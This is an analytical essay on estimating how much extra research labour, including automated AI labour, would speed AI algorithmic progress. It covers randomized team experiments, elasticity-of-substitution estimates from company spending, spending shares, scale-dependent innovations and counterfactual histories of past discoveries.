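Even a tenfold increase in labour is not enough by itself to show asymmetry, because nobody knows the elasticity at the start. If ten times the labour makes progress 1.8 times faster, the result fits both the flattening curve, which is strongly asymmetric, and a power law with an exponent of 0.26, which is symmetric. Cutting labour to a tenth would slow progress by a factor of 5.5 under the flattening curve and 1.8 under the power law, so a test of asymmetry has to both increase and reduce labour by a large factor.

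### Cutting labour and adding it

Reducing a team's labour takes far fewer people than increasing it by the same factor. Imagine a company with 50 research teams of ten people. To create 13 teams with a tenth of the labour, it picks 13 people to work alone and moves their colleagues to other projects, where they are still useful. To create 13 teams with ten times the labour, it would need 1,300 people, well over twice its research staff of 500. The results of a one-person team depend heavily on who that person is, so the company might need more than 13 of them.

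Cutting labour can also refute the asymmetric view that less labour would slow progress drastically but more would speed it up only a little. The view would be wrong if cutting labour to a tenth of its current level slowed progress by a factor of only 1.3.

Several cuts of different sizes would reveal more than a single cut. Under the power law with an exponent of 0.5, cutting labour to a half, a quarter and a tenth slows progress by factors of 1.4, 2.0 and 3.2. Under the flattening curve, the factors are 1.5, 2.5 and 5.5. If the measured slowdowns followed the flattening curve, that would suggest that labour's elasticity was already falling as labour grew.

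It would only be a sign, though, because cuts test the downward half of the claim but not the upward half. Progress could follow a power law exactly up to the present amount of labour and then stop rising. Every cut would produce the slowdown that the power law predicts, even though extra labour would not speed up progress. Extrapolating the power law upwards from those cuts would be the kind of inference that King and Zeng warn about.

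An experiment can test the effect of increasing researchers' speed without finding faster people, by giving researchers their compute more slowly. Suppose one group of ten researchers has 1,000 chips for a month, and a similar group has 100 chips for up to ten months. Each can use 1,000 chip-months in total, but the second group has ten times as long to think about each experiment. If the second group matches the first group's result after three months, it has used 300 chip-months instead of 1,000, which corresponds to a speed-up of 3.3. This is a small version of the comparison between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp.

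The method is slow and costs more in salaries. The second group can also pick up ideas that others publish during the extra months, which would make thinking time look more valuable than it is. The result also applies only to speed, since ten months of work by the same ten people doesn't show how well a hundred people would work together.

Random cuts in compute could provide a rougher test of the upward half. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much software innovation they achieve. If doubling both inputs doubles progress, a team with normal labour and a tenth of the compute makes a tenth as much progress as a team with ten times the labour and normal compute. So if cutting compute to a tenth slows progress by a factor of 5.5, ten times the labour would speed it up by a factor of 10/5.5, or about 1.8. A parallelisation penalty would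 make the speed-up from extra workers smaller.

A reader of Ho and Whitfill's essay doubted that experiments would add anything to ordinary machine-learning research, and suggested studying which research tasks are hard to automate. That would help show when AI labour will arrive, but it would show little about what abundant labour would achieve. In ordinary research, a team often gets more chips when its ideas look promising, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the chips from the quality of the ideas. Assigning budgets at random avoids this problem.

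### Changing compute as well

An experiment could vary labour and compute together by splitting teams into four groups. One keeps its normal resources, one gets twice the labour, one gets twice the compute, and one gets twice as much of both. If labour and compute are hard to substitute for each other, each adds more when the other is also plentiful, so doubling both has a larger effect than the two separate effects combined.

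| σ | Labour doubled | Compute doubled | Product of the two effects | Both doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 2.12 | 2.00 |

The combined effect of doubling both inputs is greater than the product of their separate effects when σ is below 1, and smaller when σ is above 1. Statisticians call this difference an interaction. Its direction doesn't depend on the parallelisation penalty. If the penalty raises each speed-up to the power 0.6, doubling both inputs speeds progress up by a factor of only 1.52, but for σ = 0.5 the product also falls, to 1.41, so the combined effect is still greater.

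If teams vary as much as before, this design would also need a large sample, with about 570 teams in each of the four groups to detect the interaction at σ = 0.5. With tenfold increases, fewer than ten teams in each group might be enough, because increasing both inputs would speed progress up by a factor of 10, while the product of the two separate speed-ups would be only 3.3. The interaction is also harder to detect if one input is much scarcer than the other. With a labour weight of 0.9 and σ = 0.5, doubling both inputs speeds progress up by a factor of 2.00, compared with a product of 1.91.

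The extra compute has to go into experiments aimed at the same target model. If a team uses it to aim for a larger model, the team may not be able to run more near-frontier experiments than before, and compute will look less useful than it is.

Asymmetry can exist without any interaction, as in Greenblatt's one-sided model, where more chips never raise the ceiling on labour's effect. If labour follows the flattening curve and compute follows a power law with an exponent of 0.5, doubling labour multiplies the rate of progress by 1.33 and doubling compute multiplies it by 1.41. Doubling both multiplies it by 1.89, the product of the two effects. Someone who looked only at the interaction would conclude that σ was 1 and that labour had no ceiling, although more labour alone could never double the rate of progress.

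A company that cannot test every combination of labour and compute would therefore do better to test several widely spaced amounts of labour at one level of compute. Varying compute as well would then show whether more chips raise the ceiling.

### Time, measurement and leaks between teams

It is hard to decide how long the experiment should last, because teams whose size has just changed are still using methods that suit their old size, the problem a commenter raised about SlowCorp. A company could give every team a few months to adapt before measuring anything, then check whether the gaps between teams were still changing.

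But a longer experiment brings another distortion. Fast teams use up the easy ideas sooner, which can make symmetric returns to labour look asymmetric. Suppose returns are symmetric, and both exponents in Jones's formula are 0.5. In the time a normal team takes to make its algorithm four times as efficient, a team with ten times the labour makes its algorithm 17 times as efficient, and a team with a tenth of the labour makes its algorithm 1.7 times as efficient. These gains are 2, 4.1 and 0.8 doublings, so ten times the labour appears to speed progress up by a factor of 2.1, while a tenth of the labour appears to slow it by a factor of 2.5.

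Timing each team until it reaches the same milestone avoids this. In the example, the normal team takes 3.2 times as long as the large team to make its algorithm four times as efficient, and the small team takes 3.2 times as long as the normal team. This method works whenever the effects of labour and of the remaining ideas multiply. The experiment needs several milestones, since small teams may never reach the later ones.

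The milestone should measure algorithmic progress, such as the compute a team needs to train a model to a given score. Counting papers or lines of code would reward larger teams for producing more of both. A final test on a larger model would show whether the gains carry over. Experts told Paskov and colleagues that studies of AI's effects have to restrict people to a narrow set of tasks, and that finding no effect on one task does not rule out an effect on others. Similarly, returns to labour in training small language models might differ from returns in designing new kinds of model.

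Ideas also leak between teams. Assume again that ten times the labour makes progress 3.2 times faster. If the normal teams copy a quarter of the large teams' lead, they make about 1.5 times their usual progress, and the measured speed-up falls to 2.1. This is nearer to the flattening curve's 1.8 than to the true 3.2. If the small teams copy a quarter of the normal teams' lead, the measured slowdown also falls to 2.1. A company that measured both would underestimate the value of labour but still find that returns are symmetric. A company that measured only the speed-up, and relied on intuition for the slowdown, would wrongly conclude that returns are asymmetric.

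Separating the teams reduces copying, and Paskov and colleagues' experts suggest staggered schedules for this purpose. But even a separated team of one still has the tools, data and finished models that hundreds of colleagues built, so cutting one team's labour may do much less damage than cutting everyone's at the company.

AI tools add a further difficulty, because a person who has lost nine colleagues can run more agents to replace them. The experiment then cuts labour by much less than it appears to. Each team therefore needs a fixed allowance of AI use. The AI systems should also stay the same throughout, but several of the experts complained that providers change their models during a study, often without announcing it.

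People in the experiment will inevitably know how large their team is, and those on small teams may become discouraged or work unusually hard to prove a point. The company can at least hide team sizes from the people who judge the results.

### Proposals for AI companies

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute. This is the closest of their proposals to Woodward's idea of an intervention, because random allocation is unrelated to the quality of a team or its ideas. They note that it would be expensive. It would also be hard to do at the scale that matters most, since few teams can have a cluster large enough for near-frontier experiments, and a company competing with others may not want to leave some of its best people short of chips.

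AI labour has been suggested as a cheaper substitute for people. A company can run one, ten or a hundred copies of the same agent on the same problem, so it can afford to increase or cut labour by a lot without introducing differences in skill. It can also start every group from the same code and keep the groups completely apart, which is almost impossible with people.

The results might not apply to human researchers, or to better AI systems. Copies of one agent tend to have similar ideas, so adding more of them may achieve less than adding people. If the agents can find only easy improvements, their gains will level off because of their own limits rather than those of research as a whole. AI labour also needs chips. If a hundred agents run on chips that would otherwise have run experiments, the company increases labour and cuts experiment compute at the same time, so it has to give the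 agents separate chips.

A company could introduce a more capable agent to its teams in random order, which would turn a normal launch into an experiment. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommends phased launches like this because companies often cannot give a new technology to everyone at once. The experiment would measure the value of better labour at realistic scale, but only while some teams were still waiting for the agent, and only for an improvement the size of one release.

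The cheapest test Cunningham and colleagues propose is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same compute, with twice the compute and the same researchers, and with twice as much of both. These questions follow the two-by-two design, so the answers could show an interaction. But like every test that relies on doubling, this one is sensitive to small errors. If a manager answers 1.3, 1.4 and 1.9, her answers imply that labour and compute are complements, because 1.3 × 1.4 is 1.82, which is less than 1.9. If she had rounded her first answer to 1.4, the product would be 1.96, which is more than 1.9 and implies that they are substitutes.

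Managers have no experience of working with ten times the labour or a tenth of it, so if the survey asked about those changes instead, they would have to answer from the same mental picture of research that the survey is supposed to test. Cunningham and colleagues themselves think engineers probably overstate how much AI speeds up their work, even though engineers experience that effect every day. A company could find out how far to trust its managers by asking them to predict the result of a large cut in labour before trying one on a few teams. Managers who predicted it well would deserve more trust about the effect of a large increase, although they could still be wrong about where extra labour stops helping.

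## What can be inferred from AI companies' past hiring and spending?

AI companies have enormously changed the amounts of labour and compute they use over the past decade, though not as an experiment. From records of how many people the companies hired, how much compute they used and what they paid for both, researchers might be able to answer some questions that would be too expensive to settle by experiment.

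### How purchases could reveal substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines how much a company changes its ratio of chips to researchers when their relative price changes. Whitfill and Wu use this relationship to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

They assume that each company gets its research done at the lowest possible cost. With w for the price of labour and p for the price of compute, the CES formula turns this condition into

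ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant.

The companies' choices should therefore lie on a straight line with slope σ when ln(K/L) is plotted against ln(w/p). If researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute, compute per researcher rises by 41 per cent when σ is 0.5, doubles when σ is 1 and quadruples when σ is 2.

Whitfill and Wu fit this line to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They let the constant differ between companies, so permanent differences, such as one company having better tools, don't affect the slope. They infer how research works from what the companies chose to buy, so they don't need a measure of research progress, but their results can be no more reliable than the companies' own judgement.

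### Two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu estimate that σ is 2.58 when the second input is raw compute, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. The estimate falls to −0.10 when the second input is near-frontier experiments instead. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour and experiments are useful only in a fixed ratio.

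These answers imply opposite asymmetries between adding and removing labour. With σ at 2.58 and equal weights, ten times the labour would make progress 4.6 times faster, and a tenth of the labour would make it 2.2 times slower. With σ at zero and just enough researchers for the available experiments, ten times the labour would add nothing, while a tenth of it would make progress ten times slower.

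Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways.

| Version | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to predict relative prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe all the results as qualitatively similar, which is true of the right-hand column, but the raw-compute estimate falls below 1, to 0.89, when they calculate compute prices differently. At that value, labour and compute are weak complements, and adding labour alone can raise research output only up to a limit. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a σ of 1.

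### Why one extra variable reverses the result

The two regressions differ by a single variable. In the near-frontier version, each experiment needs more compute as the largest models grow, so the equation becomes

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) × ln(K_train) + constant.

A hypothetical example shows how this changes the answer. Over ten years, a company's researchers become ten times as expensive relative to compute, its staff grows tenfold, and its research compute and training compute each grow a thousandfold.

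Compute per researcher has then risen by a factor of 100 in response to a tenfold fall in the relative price of compute, so σ is 2, since 100 is 10². But each near-frontier experiment now uses a thousand times as much compute, so the company can run no more of them than before, and experiments per researcher have fallen by a factor of 10. With compute at a tenth of its earlier relative price, each experiment is 100 times as expensive relative to a researcher. A tenfold fall in response to a hundredfold price rise gives a σ of 0.5.

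The same purchases suggest easy substitution if the company was buying raw compute, and poor substitution if it was buying experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate of σ if raw compute is the right input. The estimate does change, which seems to favour the near-frontier version.

The way they measured research compute weakens this test. They had no direct figures for it, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the second equation, and once the regression controls for it, only headcount is left to explain. The estimate of −0.10 means that, for a given amount of training compute, a 10 per cent higher relative wage went with about 1 per cent more staff. Even if raw compute were the right input, controlling for a variable that is part of the outcome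 could shift the estimate.

### The quality of the records

The assumed ratio of one to three comes from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI's later estimate of 90 per cent for experiments, mentioned in the first section, implies a ratio of nine to one. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies. The two figures for OpenAI may be based on different definitions of research and training, but they differ by a factor of 27.

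An error in the ratio does no harm if it is the same factor every year, because the constant absorbs it, but a ratio that changes over time can greatly change the results. The results for the invented company would be as follows.

| Ratio of research compute to training compute over the ten years | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Rises tenfold | 3 | 0 |
| Stays the same | 2 | 0.5 |
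| Falls tenfold | 1 | 1 |

Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. By fixing the ratio, they in effect assume that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs whose relationship they want to measure.

Their headcounts include operations and product staff as well as researchers. This also does not distort the estimates of σ if the share of researchers stays constant, but a company that starts selling products may hire salespeople faster than researchers. If the invented company's research staff had grown only fivefold while its total staff grew tenfold, the true values of σ would be 2.3 and 0.35 instead of 2 and 0.5.

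The prices of labour and compute are also partly guesswork. Financial statements give DeepMind's staff costs for 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018. For other companies and years, Whitfill and Wu estimated wages from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They priced compute at the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using.

Even with better figures, the effects of different trends would be hard to separate because they happened together. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers while training runs and workforces grew, so DeepMind's eleven years of records are closer to a single comparison between 2014 and 2024 than to eleven separate tests. Any other trend over those years, such as better research software, could have produced the same pattern.

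Companies also choose their inputs with future progress in mind. One that expects a breakthrough may order more chips and offer higher salaries. Compute per researcher and relative wages would then rise together, even if neither caused the other. To reduce this problem, Whitfill and Wu used only the part of the price change that they could predict from local wages for skilled workers. This method assumes that local wages affect a company's mix of labour and compute only through prices. The estimates barely changed. However, local wages also tend to rise over time, and they predict relative prices much less well once the regression includes training compute.

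No later work has clearly settled the matter. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, listed this as the existing evidence on how well labour replaces experiment compute and called its findings inconclusive.

### Substitution or a drift in technology

Even perfect records of hiring and spending would not be enough to measure the elasticity of substitution, σ. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in *Measurement of the Elasticity of Factor Substitution and Bias of Technical Change* (1978) that a complete history of one economy's inputs, prices and output cannot separate σ from a drift in technology without further assumptions. Such a drift makes one input steadily more productive relative to the other.

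Let b be the productivity of a unit of labour relative to a unit of compute. The condition for lowest cost then becomes

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) × ln(b) + constant.

In the invented company, compute per researcher rose by a factor of 100 while relative wages rose by a factor of 10. This history fits a σ of 2 if b never changed, but it fits a σ of 0.5 equally well if b rose by a factor of 1,000. Every value of σ except 1 fits for some drift in b. Measuring the company's research progress would not help determine σ, because each input has its own drift, and one can be set to match the purchases and the other to match the progress.

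This equation is the near-frontier one with b in place of training compute. The near-frontier model therefore assumes that drift makes a unit of research compute lose value exactly in proportion to the size of the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute model assumes no drift. Their two estimates differ so much because purchases alone cannot show which assumption is right.

Economists have looked for ways around the result. *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change* uses simulated economies to show that researchers can sometimes recover both σ and the drift. Whitfill and Wu rely on one equation, but estimating the production function together with the conditions for lowest cost works better. However, estimating the production function requires a yearly measure of each company's algorithmic progress, which the companies do not publish. It also requires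 the drift to follow a simple pattern, which it may not do if a few sudden discoveries cause it.

Researchers could also look for price changes that technology didn't cause. A sudden chip shortage that affected only some companies would be more useful than many more years of data on steadily falling compute prices.

### Growth in progress over growth in inputs

Cunningham and colleagues instead compare how fast algorithms have historically improved with how fast research inputs grew. They call the ratio of the two growth rates the return to research.

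The reasoning follows from Jones's formula in the first section, with total research effort R in place of labour. Algorithmic efficiency A then grows at a rate proportional to R^λ × A^(−β). If that rate is steady, the growth in R must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This happens when λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A, so

growth rate of A / growth rate of R = λ/β.

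Cunningham and colleagues take the numerator of this fraction from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which implies that efficiency tripled each year. They assume research inputs also tripled each year, because frontier companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew slightly more than threefold. The fraction is therefore ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

The result depends heavily on the growth rates used. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms across all of AI development improve tenfold a year, which would raise the ratio to 2.1. If efficiency tripled but research inputs only doubled, the ratio would be 1.6. The calculation also assumes steady growth, which Cunningham and colleagues do not expect to last if AI systems take over much of the research.

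Even an exact estimate of λ/β would not show how much extra labour speeds up progress today, because that depends on λ itself. The ratio is 1 whether λ and β are both 0.5 or both 0.1, but extra research effort speeds up progress much more in the first case.

Past hiring and spending also cannot reveal asymmetry, because labour and compute grew together. In the CES formula, tripling both inputs triples research effort whatever the value of σ, so a company that tripled both every year would have the same history whether σ was 0.5 or 2. The two values give different predictions only when one input grows faster than the other.

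Similar problems affect estimates that relate progress to labour alone. Ho and Whitfill estimated r, the measure of whether automated research would accelerate, for three areas of AI research. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 per cent intervals reach as low as 0.38 and as high as 3.2. They measured labour by counting everyone who had published a paper in the area, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. Chan and colleagues add that compute grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the effect attributed to researchers probably came from more compute.

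### Spending shares

A company's budget may directly reveal the elasticity of progress with respect to labour. Suppose a company spends $100 million on researchers and $200 million on experiment compute. One per cent more labour would cost $1 million, and one per cent more compute $2 million. If the company has minimised its costs, the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of research effort, so the extra compute must add twice as much as the extra labour.

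If doubling both inputs doubles research effort, the two elasticities add up to 1. Labour's elasticity is then a third and compute's is two-thirds, the same as their shares of spending. Cunningham and colleagues prove this for any number of inputs. They note that we can still infer how useful a company believed an input to be from its spending, even if the company was wrong.

The main practical problem is that companies do not publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research. Market conditions can also distort the spending shares. For example, a company that cannot get as many chips as it wants at the going price spends less on them than their usefulness would justify, which makes labour look more important than it is.

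Even if the shares were correct, they would describe only the effects of a small change from the present. In the next table, labour's share of the budget is always a third, and only σ differs.

| σ | Labour's share today | Ten times the labour | A tenth of the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | One-third | 1.4 times faster | 4.0 times slower |
| 1 | One-third | 2.2 times faster | 2.2 times slower |
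| 2 | One-third | 3.0 times faster | 1.7 times slower |

The same budget is compatible with strong asymmetry in either direction. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) models AI progress with a power law in capital and labour and calculates the exponents from 2017 data. The power law fixes σ at 1 and makes returns symmetric without any evidence about large changes, so the model applies a local estimate globally.

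Changes in spending shares over time are more informative. As compute gets cheaper relative to labour, compute's share of spending rises if σ is above 1 and falls if σ is below 1. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) used this relationship to check its assumption that σ was 1. But spending shares are calculated from prices and quantities, so this check relies on the same evidence as Whitfill and Wu's regression, and a drift in technology can bias both in the same way.

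### Gains that depend on scale

All these methods treat labour and compute as separate causes of progress, but some algorithms are worth more when a company has more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which inventions produced the 22,000-fold improvement in language-model training that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

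They first removed or replaced individual parts of a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most changes affected the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together, the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient as with the LSTM, an older design for language models, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7. Even with generous allowances for inventions they did not test, the total efficiency gain at small scale was less than a factor of 100.

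Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extended to the compute levels of 2023, the trend implied that an early transformer would need about 350 times less. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, reduced the compute needed by a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88 per cent of the improvement that the researchers could account for. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had credited the transformer with only about 20 per cent.

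The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so the figures for 2023 come from extending a trend far beyond what was tested. Better settings for the LSTM might have narrowed the gap. Gundlach and colleagues also left out advances after 2023, including much of the recent work on reinforcement learning. But when they made the difference between the trends 25 per cent larger or smaller, the two changes still accounted for most of the gains.

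When labour and compute grow together, it is hard to tell their effects apart. Suppose researchers invent a method whose advantage over the old one doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, and then all stop work. If their company increases its compute tenfold a year, its algorithmic efficiency, measured against the old method, appears to double every year. If the company also doubles its staff each year for some other purpose, comparing headcount with progress will make the gains appear to come from the new staff when they came from the added compute.

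The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same technique, mixture of experts. Their efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary transformers. If research inputs triple each year, the return to research is 0.44 with LSTMs as the baseline and zero with ordinary transformers.

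This confusion makes the historical record overstate both what extra labour would add and the harm from losing labour, so it does not by itself make returns asymmetric. Researchers with fixed compute could not have produced the gains that came from larger training runs. Once the method exists, a company with fewer researchers would still get those gains by buying more chips.

A ceiling could appear if algorithms can never get far ahead of the compute available to use them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

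C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is a model's capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed, better algorithms help until A reaches T, and after that they add nothing. More researchers would only reach the ceiling sooner.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a different explanation for the historical pattern. Companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected their compute to keep growing. With no prospect of more chips, they might have looked for methods that make better use of small training runs, as some academic laboratories already do. If so, the record of companies that were always expanding their compute is weak evidence of how much researchers could achieve without that expansion.

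## What can counterfactual histories of AI research show?

Growth rates and budgets lump thousands of discoveries together. One can also go through the past discovery by discovery and ask how events would have gone with less labour or less compute. A counterfactual history is a reasoned reconstruction of this kind, and building one takes four steps:

1. Choose one input, a date and the size of the change, such as half as many AI researchers from January 2017.
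2. Keep everything before that date as it was, and decide which later events to hold fixed.
3. Trace the consequences one link at a time, for example from missing researchers to a later paper to a later model.
4. For each link, state which observations support it.

Many historians distrust counterfactual history. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, cites E. H. Carr's complaint that counterfactuals are "parlour games", too speculative and too easily made to support a conclusion the historian already holds. Levy replies that nearly every claim about causes implies a counterfactual, so it is better to have rules for using them.

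### Rules for a good counterfactual

The best-known rules come from the political scientists Tetlock and Belkin, in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). Their six criteria are roughly these:

1. Say exactly what changes and which outcome is in question.
2. Make sure the assumptions that link the two are compatible with each other and with the change itself.
3. Alter as few established facts as possible.
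4. Use links that fit well-established theory.
5. Use links that fit well-established statistics.
6. Look for other things the links imply, and check them against the real world.

Levy adds that good counterfactuals make fairly short-term predictions, and allow for people whose reactions might push history back to its original course.

The most famous quantitative example is the economist Robert Fogel's estimate of how much poorer the United States would have been in 1890 without railways. Fogel estimated what it would have cost to move the same goods by other means, mainly water, and counted the extra cost as the railways' contribution. Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn’t Change the World?* explains that he also simulated canals that people would have built without railways. His answer was surprisingly small, at most 5 per cent of gross national product according to the Minneapolis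 Fed, though other summaries give 6 to 7 per cent.

Fogel's critics objected to what he held fixed. He had suggested that without railways Americans would have invented the internal combustion engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster replied that a theory of invention that implies cars would have arrived decades earlier should also imply that railways would have been invented, so Fogel's counterfactual breaks the second rule. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, thinks this asks too much, because we can remove the railways and leave our theories as they are, just as we can ask what would have happened if a car had hit a wall at a lower speed.

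A counterfactual without railroads also has to account for which canals would have been built. Swisher's *Reassessing Railroads and Growth* reworks Fogel's question for 1830 to 1861 with a model in which profit-seeking companies choose which canals to build. A counterfactual about AI researchers also needs to model companies' choices, because companies short of researchers would have changed how they worked.

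### The compute behind past innovations

The most detailed data on what AI discoveries needed are about compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used in the first stage of training two openly documented language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett used each innovation's original paper to estimate how many arithmetic operations its experiments took.

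Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no compute to develop, in most cases because they carried out the same mathematics more efficiently and could be checked without training a whole model. Among the others, the compute used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett estimates that limiting researchers to the compute that trained GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations.

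In Barnett's table, a cap of 10^21 operations would have allowed 15 of the 22 innovations from before 2023, but only 3 of the 14 from 2023 and 2024. This drop could mean that newer ideas need more compute, or that researchers used more because more was available. Barnett points out that under a cap, researchers would have run smaller experiments and stopped bad ones earlier.

The experiments in the table used about 1.5 × 10^24 operations in total, around 4 per cent of what Meta used to train the largest Llama 3 model. But the papers mostly leave out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. If this unreported work used 25 times as much compute as the published experiments, the total would be about the same as for that training run.

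These figures measure compute, so inferring the effect of labour from them requires a model. If a discovery needed far less compute than researchers had, more chips would probably not have brought it sooner. Something else must have delayed it, which could have been a shortage of researchers, a missing earlier idea or bad luck. Estimating the effect of labour therefore requires assumptions about how many people were looking for the discovery and how the chance of success rises with their number.

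### Innovations that pay off at scale

Josephson (2025) takes a less favourable view of small experiments in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an essay for Epoch AI. He divides innovations into those that help at every scale and those that help mainly when compute is abundant. The essay draws on his team's preprint, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025). The team reviewed several families of language models, including GPT, BERT, LLaMA and DeepSeek, and tested some of the methods on small models, the larger with about 165 million parameters.

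Together, three innovations that help at every scale cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. For innovations that depend on scale, the team relied mainly on published results. They estimate that the transformer cut compute by a factor of 20 to 50, mixture of experts (which uses only part of a model for each word) by about 7, and sparse attention (in which each word draws on only some of the earlier ones) by 4.8 to 7. Josephson concludes that scale-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99 per cent of the gains, and that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop them.

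The 99 per cent figure depends on how one compares multiples. The three scale-dependent gains multiply to a factor of between about 670 and 2,450, next to which a factor of 3.5 looks tiny. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the three account for about 85 per cent of the total.

The claim about development is weaker. According to Barnett, the experiments in the original transformer paper used 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. That is about a millionth of the compute used to train the largest Llama 3 model. Sanderson and colleagues took their estimate of 20 to 50 from the transformer paper's translation results, so a very large gain was already visible at small scale. They accept that researchers may first find scale-dependent innovations in small experiments.

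Their experiments do little to settle the matter. They tested only one scale-dependent method, multi-query attention. It brought no gain in training, but it wasn't designed to, since it mainly reduces the memory a finished model needs when it generates text.

An innovation can therefore be worth more at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues also found for the transformer, without being hard to discover at small scale. Returns to labour depend on whether researchers can tell from small experiments which ideas will be worth more at large scale.

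### Ten million times the compute

Greenblatt and Lifland observe that research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, and this growth also provides a historical test. If labour and compute were useful only in a narrow range of proportions, labour would have become a hard limit and additional chips would have stopped helping, but they have continued to help.

A commenter on Greenblatt and Lifland's essay replied that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that their number may hardly have grown, so researchers never had to handle a large increase in them. The commenter then imagined that companies had obtained all those chips but could never run an experiment larger than AlexNet. There might have been too few people to plan all the small experiments, and extra chips might well have stopped helping. One reply was that programs could have searched through huge numbers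 of small experiments without much human planning. The commenter agreed that such searches would change the conclusion.

Barnett's growth rates allow a rough check on the near-frontier account. If useful experiments had to stay at a fixed fraction of the largest training runs, they would have needed to grow as fast as those runs. Davidson estimates that near-frontier experiments grew close to fourfold a year, while the experiments in Barnett's list grew only 2.5-fold a year. At those rates, the published experiments would have shrunk over seven years to about a twenty-fifth of their earlier size relative to the frontier, yet they continued to produce new methods.

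This is evidence against the view that researchers strictly need near-frontier experiments to discover new methods. It is much weaker evidence about whether they need them to confirm that a method works, because companies rarely publish the large tests they run before adopting one. Barnett's list also leaves out everything after the first stage of training. The commenter doubted that anyone could have developed reasoning models, or models that use tools, by experimenting on something as weak as GPT-2, and these data can't resolve that doubt.

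Greenblatt and Lifland also consider aiming for a smaller model. They estimate that using 1,000 times less training compute would be equivalent to losing a bit over four years of algorithmic progress, which an automated company could make up if its research went many times faster at the smaller scale. The commenter found this plausible.

Even if the near-frontier account is wrong, the history of compute covers only ratios of compute to labour that the field has already experienced. For most of that history, compute per researcher was rising. A sudden abundance of AI labour would lower it, and that had not happened on any large scale by 2025.

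### Half as many researchers from 2017

Suppose that from January 2017 the world had half as many AI researchers at each date as it really did, with the same mix of ability and the same compute for experiments. How far behind would the field have been at the end of 2024?

In a counterfactual with fewer AI researchers, the reason for the reduction affects what else changes and when. If investors had lost faith in AI, companies would have hired fewer people but also bought fewer chips. If universities had trained fewer students, the change would have had to start years before 2017. Simply removing half the researchers, with no account of how it happened, is what Levy calls a "miracle" counterfactual. Virmajoki's defence applies here, since changing only the number of researchers isolates the effect of labour better than a more realistic story would.

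The assumption that compute stays fixed is also artificial. Companies bought more chips partly because researchers kept producing impressive models. With worse models, they would probably have bought fewer, and progress would have slowed further. D therefore measures the direct effect of labour but excludes this additional delay.

The evidence is best on whether someone else would have made the same discovery. Barnett's table gives a date for each innovation, and some close pairs stand out:

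| Problem | First method | Second method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting large models across many chips | Tensor parallelism, September 2019 | ZeRO, October 2019 | 17 days |
| Reducing the memory that attention uses | Rabe and Staats, December 2021 | FlashAttention, May 2022 | 5.5 months |
| Computing with 8-bit numbers | Noune and colleagues, June 2022 | LLM.int8(), August 2022 | 10 weeks |

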